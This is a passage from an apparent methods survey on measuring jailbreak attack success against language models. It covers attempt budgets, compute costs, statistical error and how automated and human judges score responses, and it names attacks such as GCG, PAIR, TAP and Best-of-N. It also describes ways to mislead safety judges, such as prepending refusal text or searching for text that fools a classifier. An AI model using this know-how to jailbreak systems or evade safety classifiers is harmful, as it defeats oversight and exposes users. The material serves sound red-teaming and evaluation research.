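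A paper can overlook the distinction between safe and unsafe prompts even in a well-known control set. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes XSTest as 450 samples for testing over-refusal on benign queries, but Kaiyom and colleagues describe the same set as a mixture of safe and unsafe prompts. Anyone who counts every refusal on the full set as over-refusal will penalise a model for correctly refusing the unsafe prompts.

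### Requests too dangerous to publish or to check

The most important requests to test may be impossible to publish, and ordinary annotators may be unable to check them. A precise question about a biological weapon could itself help someone build one, and only a specialist can tell whether it asks for anything dangerous. Researchers who want to publish their prompt sets therefore have a reason to keep such requests vague or leave them out.

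Leaving these subjects out would hide important results. In the MLCommons test, weapons capable of mass harm were one of the two subjects on which attacks most increased unsafe responses. Models rarely gave unsafe responses to plain requests about the sexual exploitation of children, but did so more often under attack. Maple and colleagues consulted child-safety experts about how to handle that category. They withhold the attack prompts but let approved reviewers see the evidence.

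Li and colleagues interviewed a developer of a mental-health benchmark, who said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to identify harm in their own field. Getting them to agree took several training sessions and several rounds of labelling. Other interviewees saw such disagreement as a real feature of the subject, which would make it wrong to train experts to agree. A compiler who takes that view can record how the experts split on each request and report the ASR separately for the requests they agreed on.

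Secret requests still need checking, even though fewer people can check them. A compiler can publish the rule, the number of requests in each category, the no-attack rates and the experts' level of agreement without releasing any dangerous requests. Outsiders need at least this information to tell whether a company's private set resembles the one in the worked example, where 30 of every hundred requests are harmless.

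## Running the attacks and counting the attempts

After choosing the requests, a tester has to decide how many times an attack may try each one. A model's responses vary, so an attack that fails on the first try may succeed on the tenth, and a paper that allows ten tries will usually report a higher ASR than one that allows a single try. This section assumes a perfect judge, but real judges make mistakes that build up over many tries and make the problems below worse.

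### One try and many

Suppose a tester has n base requests. Let s(i, b) be 1 if the b-th response to request i is a success and 0 if it isn't. The one-shot rate is the average of s(1, 1), s(2, 1), …, s(n, 1).

ASR@B allows up to B responses per request and counts a request as a success if any of them succeeds:

ASR@B = [m(1) + m(2) + … + m(n)] / n, where m(i) is the largest of s(i, 1), …, s(i, B)

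Once a request has succeeded, further responses can't change m(i), so testers usually stop there to save money. A request that first succeeds on the 99th try counts as much towards ASR@100 as one that succeeds on the first.

For a single request, the effect of extra tries is easy to work out if the tries are independent and each succeeds with the same probability p. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and K tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so:

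probability of at least one success in K tries = 1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01, this gives 1% for one try, 10% for ten, 63% for 100 and 98% for 392. The formula suits an attack that repeatedly sends the same prompt or random variations of it, but not one that revises its prompt after each refusal, because p then changes from one try to the next.

A one-shot rate for a whole set of requests doesn't determine its ASR@B, because requests differ in difficulty. Take two sets that both have a one-shot rate of 20%:

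| | Every request succeeds with p = 0.2 | A fifth of requests always succeed, the rest never |
|---|---|---|
| One try | 20% | 20% |
| At least one success in ten tries | 89% | 20% |
| Ten successes in ten tries | almost 0% | 20% |

Any other set with a one-shot rate of 20% will fall between these extremes, with an ASR@10 between 20% and 89%, if its tries are independent. Converting a published one-shot rate into an ASR@10 therefore requires knowing how the successes are spread over the requests.

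### Rates that measure different things

The best-documented case of a comparison that ignored the number of attempts comes from Huang and colleagues, who tested their own attack method against an older one on Llama 2 13B and reported success rates of 89% and 31%, respectively. Chouldechova and colleagues reread the description of the experiment and found that the newer method sampled eight responses under each of 49 combinations of settings, for 392 responses per request. Software then picked the most promising one for the judge. The older method used 500 steps to improve its prompt but got only one response to the final version.

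A request with even a 1% chance of success per response would probably succeed at least once in 392 responses, so the 89% figure doesn't show that the newer method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have used 392 of the 500 prompts that the older method produced along the way.

They explain the mistake by distinguishing an estimate from an estimand. The estimate is the number a test produces, such as 89%. The estimand is the quantity that number is meant to approximate, such as the probability that a new harmful request from the same population would succeed within 392 responses. A medical trial would make the same mistake if it compared the share of patients who survive two years on a new drug with the share who survive three years on the old one. Both shares might be accurate, and enrolling more patients would make them more precise, but they would still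 measure different quantities.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested the original paper's claim that the settings themselves made the model more vulnerable. They collected 49 responses to each of 100 plain requests under each combination of settings, using the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. The one-shot rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try, but more of them had a small chance instead of practically none, and those small chances add up over 49 tries.

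Some elaborate attacks may therefore owe much of their success to the number of tries. In the comparison of 17 jailbreak methods described in the last section, the methods got about 50 tries per request, but the plain requests got only one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain request to Llama 2 7B 50 times, at a temperature of 2.0, and got at least one successful response for 83% of the requests. The best published attack on that model had scored 88%, and most of the others below 60%.

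The 83% and 88% are not directly comparable because Chouldechova and colleagues couldn't use the original comparison's judge, though they expect the judges to agree on most responses. The set also contains harmless requests, which raise both figures. Even so, anyone who reports ASR@50 for a new attack should show that it beats asking the plain question 50 times.

Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. When they sent Llama 2 7B each plain request 100 times instead of once, the share of requests that succeeded at least once rose from zero to half, as scored by the language model that applied StrongREJECT's criteria.

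### Giving every attack the same number of calls

The obvious remedy is to give every attack the same number of calls to the target model. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) did this for 11 attacks on five models, allowing up to 100 calls per request. It counted every response the target generated as a call, including refusals, blocked answers, warm-up responses and each response in a batch.

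The ranking of the attacks depended on how many calls they were allowed. On Llama 3.1 8B, an attack called TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls, compared with 43.5% for one called Best-of-N. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N reached 96.0% and TAP 91.5%. The table shows five of the eight attacks that He and colleagues ranked on JailbreakBench's requests, with ASRs averaged over the five models and ranks in brackets.

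| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% (1) | 83.8% (1) | 97.8% (1) | 99.4% (1) |
| TAP | 16.4% (2) | 36.4% (2) | 59.6% (2=) | 71.6% (4) |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% (3) | 27.2% (4) | 59.6% (2=) | 78.6% (2) |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% (6) | 24.4% (6) | 55.0% (4) | 77.2% (3) |
| PAIR | 0.8% (8) | 29.8% (3) | 43.0% (6) | 54.4% (6) |

PAIR would rank above Best-of-N in a paper that tested only at five calls, but 24 points behind it in one that tested only at 100. Publishing the whole curve requires no extra testing, because a tester who runs 100 calls already knows which requests succeeded within five.

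Giving each attack the same number of calls doesn't produce one ranking for all models either. On GPT-4o, TAP still led Best-of-N by 85.0% to 54.5% after 100 calls on HarmBench's requests. Attacks that consist of a few fixed templates are also hard to place on the curve. CodeAttack has only eight templates, so it can't use more than eight calls when the target runs at temperature 0. It still averaged 90.7% on HarmBench, well above TAP's result with 100 calls.

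Nguyen and colleagues reversed a ranking in a less controlled comparison. On Vicuna 7B, an attack that rewrites the request beat a science-fiction template by 32 points when the attack could generate up to 25 responses and the template only one. When both could generate up to five, the template won by 50 points. But the lower limit also cut the rewriting attack's separate searches from five to one, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the number of responses alone.

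### Costs that a count of calls leaves out

He and colleagues chose calls to the target because every attack without inside access has to make them, and anyone can count them. Companies also limit how many calls a user can make and may suspend accounts that keep sending harmful prompts. But some attacks make fewer calls to the target by doing more work elsewhere. To reach 60% on Llama 3.1 8B, ReNeLLM needed one call to the target per request but averaged 17.5 calls to the attacker's own model. PAIR needed an allowance of 13 calls to the target but averaged 7.1 to the attacker's model. An attacker worried about losing an account would prefer ReNeLLM, while one with little computing power might prefer PAIR.

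Neither count includes the length of the prompts and responses, the price of each call, or the calls to software that checks prompts before an attack sends them. Both also leave out human work, so a template that took an expert weeks to perfect adds no more to either count than one written in a minute.

Counting responses is even less informative for attacks that use a model's internals. Beyer and colleagues calculate that GCG, the older method in the 89% and 31% comparison, runs text through the model 256,000 times per request at its default settings while improving its prompt, but then needs only one finished response. PAIR asks for up to 60 finished responses, so counting responses would make it seem to need up to 60 times as much computation as GCG, when it needs far less. Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing attacks either at the same amount of computation or at the same success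 rate.

Measuring computation directly puts such attacks on one scale. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Their approximation for running text through a model is:

FLOPs ≈ 2 × number of parameters × number of tokens

A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 trillion operations to process 250 tokens. Ehghaghi and colleagues add up the operations used by the target, the attacker's model and the judge, and plot the success rate against the total. On one model without safety training, all three attacks succeeded on every request within ten steps. However, GCG needed 59.3 trillion operations per request to reach a 50% success rate, while a set of templates needed 9.2 trillion.

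Computation is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Ehghaghi and colleagues report that GCG needed 20 times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate on the 7B version of Qwen2.5 as on the 0.5B version, and conclude that larger models resist it better. But the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so the same number of steps would take roughly 15 times as much computation. The drop in GCG's success rate after ten steps, from 99% on the smaller model to 73% on the larger, is better evidence of resistance. The total also includes the computation used to judge the answers, which an attacker who reads them wouldn't need.

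He and colleagues object that nobody outside a company can calculate how many operations its private models use, and that two attacks using equal computation may send the target very different numbers of suspicious prompts. Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores delays and memory limits. Reporting calls to the target, calls to other models, tokens and computation in separate columns is better because it lets readers combine the figures to suit a particular attacker, which they can't do if given only a combined total.

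### Succeeding once and succeeding reliably

ASR@B requires only one success, which is the right rule for an attacker who can retry easily and recognise a good answer. For example, a reader who wants Larkspur 2, the invented detective-novel model, to name the teapot thief can keep asking until it does, if the reader can tell the true answer from a made-up one. The rule is also right for a developer whose product must never produce a certain kind of content, since a single response can do the damage.

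Other threats require an attack that works reliably. Someone who hides an instruction in a CV may get only one chance with each recruiter. Someone who sells a jailbreak needs it to work for buyers who won't adjust it. A novice asking about a dangerous procedure may be unable to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, and so unable to pick the best of 100 answers.

Reliability can mean success on repeated tries at one request or success across many requests. If each try at a request succeeds with probability p, the probability that all k tries succeed is p^k, which is why the two sets in the first table differ so much in the last row. For many requests, suppose someone needs answers to 20 questions and each try has a 75% chance of working. The chance of getting all 20 answers on the first try is 0.3%, but it rises to 73% if the person can try each question three times. *AI Security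 Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) applies a standard of this second kind, calling a jailbreak universal if it works on more than 75% of the requests in at least one dangerous subject. It also estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for several commercial models.

Prompts that succeed once often fail when sent again. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) took prompts that had already produced a harmful response and sent each one 100 more times. At temperature 1, the text prompts worked only about 30% of the time, ranging from 15% on Gemini Pro to 46% on Claude Sonnet. The search had kept each prompt because of a single success, so many of them probably succeeded by chance. At temperature 0, most of the prompts either worked consistently or failed consistently.

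Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) report that attack success rates fall by up to 30 percentage points when a prompt has to succeed more than once. In their main results, requiring ten successes in a row instead of one cut the rate by 12 to 24 points in each of 11 combinations of attack, target and judge. The drop came from inconsistent judges, so it isn't evidence that the attacks are unreliable. When the researchers set the judge's temperature to 0, so that it always gave the same verdict on the same response, requiring ten successes gave exactly the same rate as requiring one. The perfect judge assumed here would also have produced no drop. The resampled prompts in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* are therefore better evidence about the reliability of attacks.

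Showing that an attack is reliable also takes more tries than showing that it can work, which requires only one success. Ten successes in ten tries show, with 95% confidence, only that p, the chance of success on each try, is above about 0.74, because an attack with p = 0.74 would succeed ten times in a row about 5% of the time.

### Sampling error

Even when two tests follow the same rules, their results will differ by chance. If an attack succeeds on a share r of n requests, an approximate 95% confidence interval is:

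r ± 1.96 × √(r × (1 − r) / n)

If an attack succeeds on 60 of 100 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 60% plus or minus 9.6 percentage points. A rival attack that succeeds on 67 of a different 100 requests may therefore be no better.

The approximation is unreliable near 0% and 100%, where many safety results lie. If a model refuses all 50 requests, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as though the test had proved that the attack never works. The Wilson interval, which Monteuuis and colleagues use, gives an upper limit of about 7% in this case.

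Collecting more responses per request reduces the error less when the requests differ more in how often they succeed. Suppose a tester collects ten responses to each of 100 requests and averages all 1,000 verdicts to estimate the one-shot rate. If every request has a 20% chance of succeeding on each attempt, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points. If a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, the margin is 7.8 points, the same as with one response each, because repeating a request that always gives the same result adds no information. Calculating the margin as though there were 1,000 separate requests will therefore often make it too small.

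Monteuuis and colleagues may have overstated the number of results behind their intervals. They calculate the intervals from 5,000 results, described as 1,000 prompts run with five random seeds each. Elsewhere they say that the evaluation set has ten prompts and that changing one result moves the rate by ten points. Five runs of ten prompts would give only 50 results. At a success rate of 80%, the margin of error would be about 11 points with 50 independent results, compared with about 1 point with 5,000.

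When two attacks run on the same requests, the tester should compare them request by request. He et al. used 200 requests on Llama 3.1 8B, and after 100 calls Best-of-N had failed on eight and TAP on 17. If TAP also failed on all eight of Best-of-N's failures, the two differ on nine requests, and Best-of-N won all nine. Two equally good attacks would produce such a one-sided result only about once in 250 tests. If the attacks never failed on the same request, they differ on 25 requests, of which Best-of-N won 17 and lost eight. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about once in nine tests. The totals alone don't show how many failures the attacks shared. TAP's 17-point lead at five calls is much harder to explain by chance.

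He and colleagues checked their curves by bootstrapping, which meant resampling their requests 2,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the curves each time. The curves kept their overall shapes, though some attacks' intervals overlapped. The intervals cover only variation from the choice of requests, not variation in the prompts and responses that running the attacks again would produce.

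### Settings that papers leave out

A confidence interval also can't correct for differences in how two teams ran the model. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable setups, varying the chat template (the hidden markup that separates the user's words from the model's), the precision of the model's stored numbers and the filter for unusable characters. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85%. Without the system message, it fell to 47%. In another test, on Llama 2 7B, mishandling a single invisible space cut the ASR by 28%. A typical response wouldn't reveal any of these details, so a reader could easily mistake the differences in ASR for progress in attack or defence.

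Researchers disagree about how much the target model's temperature matters. Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that papers need not report it, because changing it from 0 to 1 didn't change the ranking of the attacks. But it did change individual success rates by up to 18 points, which is more than the gap between many published attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues found that temperature can greatly affect the best of 49 responses even when it hardly affects the one-shot rate. Papers that report an ASR@B should therefore give the temperature.

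Many researchers test at temperature 0 to get repeatable results. Beyer and colleagues point out that real chatbots usually sample their answers at random, so a model that looks safe at temperature 0 may still give harmful answers in use. Temperature 0 also doesn't guarantee repeatable results from a commercial service. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 ordinary prompts ten times each to two Claude models at temperature 0. Haiku 4.5's answers were identical 98.5% of the time, but Sonnet 4.6's only 58.5%.

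*The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often such variation changes a refusal. In models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, refusal decisions flipped between random seeds at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. A single response agreed with the result from several responses 92.5% of the time, and the paper recommends at least three responses per prompt. Three may be enough to show what a model usually does, but if each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, three responses will include no harmful answer 97% of the time.

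Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they release. The researchers had to run new experiments because the existing logs lacked the detail to recalculate the rates. A log of repeated tries needs the settings and version already described for a catalogue entry, along with the maximum number of tries, the stopping rule, the definition of a try, and every response in order, including the failures.

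### Predicting the result of many tries from a few

Running 1,000 tries on each of several hundred requests is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate ASR@1000 from a smaller test. The easy case is estimating the result for fewer tries than the tester collected. If c of n responses to a request succeeded, the probability that a random choice of B of them includes a success is:

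1 − C(n − c, B) / C(n, B)

Here C(n, B) is the number of ways to choose B items from n. With two successes in ten responses, the estimate for five tries is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The tester then averages these estimates over all the requests. This method requires the full set of responses, so a tester who stops at the first success can't use it.

Estimating success over more attempts than were collected is harder. The obvious method, which estimates p for each request from its share of successes and puts that into 1 − (1 − p)^K, fails for difficult requests. A request with p = 0.005 has a 61% chance of producing no successes in 100 tries, in which case the method predicts that it will never succeed, although it has a 99% chance of succeeding within 1,000.

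Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead estimate how p varies across the whole set. They assume that the values follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, and find the two parameters, α and β, that best explain the observed successes. To predict the result of N tries from n, they then use:

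predicted ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n / N)^α

Suppose 60% of requests succeed within 100 tries and α is 0.4. Raising the number of tries to 1,000 multiplies the unbroken 40% by 0.1^0.4, or about 0.4. This leaves 16%, so the predicted ASR@1000 is 84%.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 requests, with 12 combinations of attack, target and judge. From 100 tries per request, they predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. They can also estimate how many tries an attack needs to reach a given success rate. In one case they predicted 466 tries for 95%, and the true number was 484. That was an easier test, because they had already run 200 tries per request.

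Their confidence interval for a prediction accounts for uncertainty in α but treats ASR@n as exact. An ASR@n of 60% measured on 159 requests has a margin of error of nearly 8 points when generalised to other requests, so the interval will be too narrow for that use.

Under Feng and colleagues' formula, every tenfold increase in tries reduces the share of requests still unbroken by the same factor. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues instead that each tenfold increase breaks a larger proportion of the remaining requests than the last, because extremely resistant requests are rarer than a Beta distribution implies. Feng and colleagues' results partly fit this. Nine of their 12 predictions were too low, two were too high and one was exact, though most of the misses were small.

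Biroli also counts prompt variations separately from the responses to each, rather than combining them into a single count of tries. Suppose half of all variations always work and the other half never do. Ten responses to one variation give a 50% chance of success, while one response to each of ten variations gives 99.9%. Biroli's five-parameter model predicted the results of 10,000 variations from tests with 100. The tests covered small open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most tests varied the prompt by adding noise to its representation inside the model, which an outsider can't do to a hosted product. Biroli's model doesn't apply to attacks that learn from earlier responses.

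Both approaches assume that every request has some chance of success, however small, so both predict an ASR close to 100% if the attacker keeps trying long enough. If a filter reliably blocks some requests, both approaches will overestimate the ASR. A prediction for 10,000 tries also has little practical meaning for a commercial service that would suspend the attacker's account after a few dozen.

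## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

Two judges can report very different success rates for the same responses, sometimes because of mistakes and sometimes because they define a successful attack differently. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight language models judge the same 900 responses. The share each model marked as complying with the harmful request ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%.

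### What counts as success

Researchers use three main standards. The loosest counts any response that isn't a refusal as a success. A stricter one requires the model to give the kind of content the base request asked for. The strictest also requires that content to be correct and useful. The table applies all three to Larkspur 2, the invented detective-novel model, when a user asks who stole the teapot. The correct answer is the gardener.

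| Response | Not refusing | Complying | Correct and useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to discuss the ending | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| Tells a story that never names a thief | Success | Failure | Failure |
| Names the vicar | Success | Success | Failure |
| Names the gardener | Success | Success | Success |

The best-known criticism of the loosest standard comes from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. An earlier paper had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for simply translating requests into Scots Gaelic. Its sample response, cut off partway, seemed to show GPT-4 starting to explain how to make a bomb. When Souly and colleagues repeated the attack and read the full responses, they found nothing anyone could use. Their scoring formula gives such answers little or no credit:

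score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A language model sets "refused" to 1 or 0 and rates how specific and how convincing the response is, each from 1 to 5. The software rescales these two ratings to run from 0 to 1 and averages them, so a response rated 3 for being specific and 5 for being convincing scores (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75. A refusal scores 0, and so does a response with the lowest rating on both.

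Souly and colleagues also found that attacks which get past a model's refusals tend to make its answers worse. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this without checking dangerous instructions. They trained models to refuse questions on harmless subjects such as mathematics and biology, jailbroke the models, and marked the answers. Accuracy dropped consistently across eight attacks, by up to 92% in mathematics.

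The StrongREJECT formula doesn't check facts, so a confident falsehood can score well. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 154 responses in which models answered a harmful request with deliberate errors instead of refusing. StrongREJECT, using Gemini 3 Flash, counted 95.5% as successes. Four other methods using the same model counted between 57% and 82%, and letting a simple judge search the web made almost no difference. Nobody checked that every answer was wrong, so a few of these verdicts may have been right.

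Wu and colleagues' method splits a response into steps, looks for evidence on each one, checks their order, and scores whether someone could follow the whole procedure. It still passed 42% of the deliberately false answers. The researchers also applied it to a sample of responses that four public benchmarks had counted as successes. On three of the benchmarks, it rejected between 22% and 51% of the sampled responses.

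The right standard depends on the purpose of the test. A false recipe for a weapon gives an attacker little help, but the model that wrote it may still have broken its developer's rule, as Wu and colleagues accept. A racist joke has no correct version, so the strictest standard doesn't suit it. Compilers can avoid choosing a single standard by recording refusal, compliance and correctness separately.

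Someone still has to decide how to classify ambiguous replies. In Bin Safi's study, some models that were asked how to steal something, such as card data, explained how to protect it instead. Classifying these replies as evasions rather than refusals raised the share of non-refusals recorded by one judge, Claude Opus 5, by 8.9 percentage points, but hardly changed the share of compliant responses.

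### Matching refusal phrases

The simplest automatic judge is a list of phrases that models use when they refuse. A program counts a response as a success if it doesn't begin with any of them. This takes almost no computing and always scores the same response the same way, but it can test only the loosest standard of success, and it does that badly. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent. The model instead warned parents about the danger, and phrase matching counted the response as a success.

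Davis and colleagues ran phrase matching on the 1,361 responses that Souly and colleagues had paid people to label. It counted 73% of them as successes, compared with 21% for the human labelers. In Souly and colleagues' own test, phrase matching also tended to give higher scores to the attacks that people scored lower, with a rank correlation of −0.39.

Phrase matching also misses some successes, because a model may apologise and then comply. Davis and colleagues found that it missed 27 of the 270 successes among 596 labelled responses from HarmBench. A different list of phrases, tried in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), marked under 1% of responses as unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones. Readers therefore can't assume that phrase matching always exaggerates the ASR.

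### Trained classifiers

Researchers can instead train a model specifically to label responses. HarmBench comes with a classifier that takes the base request and the response and outputs yes or no for whether the attack succeeded. Moderation filters are also classifiers, but they detect harmful content in general, so they may flag an offensive refusal and miss a dangerous answer written in neutral language.

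*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested the HarmBench classifier and three small language models as judges of the same 596 responses, using the majority verdict of three people as the reference. Precision is the share of the responses a judge marked harmful that people also labelled harmful. Recall is the share of the responses people labelled harmful that the judge also marked harmful. The last column is calculated from these figures and the number of responses that people labelled harmful, which was 270.

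| Judge | Precision | Recall | ASR it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |
| Majority of three people | n/a | n/a | 45% |

The classifier was also much harder to mislead with added text. Gao added a refusal sentence to the start of responses that each judge had correctly flagged as harmful, leaving the harmful part unchanged. Between 39% and 88% of the language models' verdicts changed to "harmless", compared with 0.4% of the classifier's.

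However, anyone can download the classifier and search for text that fools it. A short search found text that changed its classification of 21 of 30 responses.

### Prompted language models

A general-purpose model can judge responses if a tester gives it the base request, the response and written criteria. This method is easy to adapt to a new rule, but the results depend heavily on the model and the wording.

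Gao tested only three small models, did not tune the instructions, and left frontier models for future work, so the low recall figures don't show that language models in general make poor judges. Bin Safi's eight judges included larger models, such as Claude Opus 5. The eight judges sorted two sets of 900 responses into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. The table gives the share that five of the judges marked as compliant.

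| Judge | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 19.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.7% | 17.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 18.2% |

Small judges usually label compliant responses "evasive", especially when the attack used fiction or the past tense. On the second set, Llama 3.1 8B found no compliance but still agreed with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 78% of the responses. Gemini had marked 72% of them as refusals, so a judge that always answered "refusal" would have reached 72% agreement. Bin Safi recommends publishing the number of responses given each label, which takes no extra work and would have shown that Llama never labelled a response compliant.

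Compliance rates also vary among larger judges. Even without the three weakest judges, the highest rate was 2.0 times the lowest on the first set and 2.7 times on the second. People who labelled a sample found more compliance than any judge did, an estimated 27% on the first set and 28% on the second. But these estimates are only as precise as ones from random samples of 59 and 33 responses, so they can't show which of the stronger judges is best.

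Other recent checks of judges against people are encouraging but small. *Single Canonical Prompts* compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 with one human labeller on 185 responses and found a kappa of 0.86. Timm and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to score whether a response complied, whether it was relevant, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained, and counted an attack as successful only when all three scores were high enough. This judge agreed with people on 89% of 600 responses. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless responses and missed 23.6% of the real successes.

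In biology, it missed 33%. At that rate, a perfect biology jailbreak would score about 67%, below the 75% that Timm and colleagues require of a universal jailbreak. Their leaderboard may therefore understate the number of universal jailbreaks.

A judge's accuracy depends on its criteria as well as its underlying model. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judging methods, five of which used the same model. The most accurate, JADES, breaks a request into smaller questions and scores the response on each. Its verdicts matched human judgments on 92.3% of one set of responses and 95.2% of another, higher rates than StrongREJECT achieved. JADES's developers created the first set, but a rival group created the second.

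The second set excluded refusals, which makes judging harder. JailbreakBench's method, which uses a single overall verdict, was 85.5% accurate on it. But 78% of the responses came from failed attacks, so a judge that always recorded a failure would have been 78% accurate. More than a third of the attacks that JailbreakBench's method recorded as successes had failed.

A judge's high agreement with human raters doesn't show that it checks facts, because the raters may not have checked them either. In Wu and colleagues' test, the judge JADES counted 79% of the deliberately false answers as successes.

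#### Reconstructing the request from the answer

Davis and colleagues proposed a different approach in October 2026. It tests whether someone who saw only the answer could work out what the user had asked for:

1. A language model reads the response alone and writes the request that its content would answer. It ignores anything that the response merely repeats or declines to provide. If nothing is left, the attack has failed.
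2. The model then writes five decoys, which resemble the original request but ask for something different.
3. In a separate comparison for each decoy, the model sees the original request, the reconstruction and the decoy. It picks whichever candidate asks for the same thing as the original, or neither.
4. The attack succeeds if the reconstruction wins most of the comparisons.

If Larkspur 2 writes a story in which the gardener confesses to taking the teapot, the model should be able to reconstruct the question about the thief. It should fail if the story is only about a pleasant tea party. But a story in which the vicar confesses would lead to the same question, so the method tests whether Larkspur 2 complied, not whether its answer was correct.

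Davis and colleagues tried three small models as judges. With a plain yes-or-no question, the reported ASR of one attack ranged from 6% to 88% depending on the model, compared with 36% to 48% with reconstruction. Each model also guided its own run of the attack, so the three judged different sets of responses. However, reconstruction gave similar rates for all three runs, which suggests that most of the 82-point gap came from differences in how the models judged the responses.

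The researchers describe their method as conservative, meaning that it is more likely to miss a success than to report a false one. That was true on the HarmBench responses, where it found 39% to 71% of the successes, and 85% to 89% of the successes it reported were real. On Souly and colleagues' responses, two of the three models produced more false successes than misses and so slightly overstated the ASR.

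A trained classifier may still be the better choice. Gao found that HarmBench's classifier caught 97% of the successes in the same HarmBench responses, with almost the same precision. Davis and colleagues say they left such classifiers out of their comparison because developers had trained them on the labelled responses used in the test. Gao, however, describes those responses as a validation set, which developers normally keep separate from training data.

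### People

The accuracy figures so far were calculated as if human labels were correct, but people also disagree with each other. Two experts in *GuidedBench* (2025) gave the same label to 93% of 700 responses. In *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025), three experts all agreed on 91 of 100 conversations. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), two people agreed on only 76% of 288 responses. If each marked about half the responses as harmful, that is a kappa of 0.52.

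In the last of these studies, GPT-5-mini agreed with one person on 82.3% of responses and with the other on 81.2%. The paper presents this as evidence of reliability, because the two people agreed with each other less often than the model agreed with either of them. But when two people give opposite verdicts, a judge will match one of them whatever it answers. On the responses where the two people agreed, GPT-5-mini matched their verdict about 92% of the time. This figure is more useful, though it covers only the clearer cases.

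Human labellers can make the same mistakes as software. When Gao had two people check responses with added text, a refusal at the start misled one of them twice. Timm and colleagues' labellers were experienced at attacking models but not specialists in biology or chemistry. They judged whether an answer was specific enough for an expert to assess, not whether it was right.

Cost also limits how much people can label. Souly and colleagues spent $2,500 to have five people label 1,361 responses, or about $1.80 per response. At that price, labelling 100 responses to each of 200 requests would cost over $36,000. Most testers therefore have people label a sample and use it to estimate how often an automatic judge is wrong.

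### Estimating the true success rate

Let *a* be the true success rate when each base request gets one response. The true positive rate (TPR, another name for recall) is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it marks as successes. Real successes make up a share *a* of the responses and failures make up 1 − *a*, so:

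expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can make two equally safe models look different. In their example, both models have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The TPR and FPR in the table follow from the figures they give.

| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 80% | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46% |
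| Model B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 80% | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 60% |

A judge's accuracy can depend on which model wrote the responses. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error they seldom made with other models. In *MultiBreak* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini agreed with people fairly well on responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a kappa of 0.74, but its kappa was about zero on responses from DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B.

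A judge's errors can also vary with the attack. Attacks that add strings of nonsense may produce strange responses that the judge wrongly counts as successes. Using the same judge for every attack therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

If a tester knows the judge's error rates, the formula can be rearranged to recover the true rate:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

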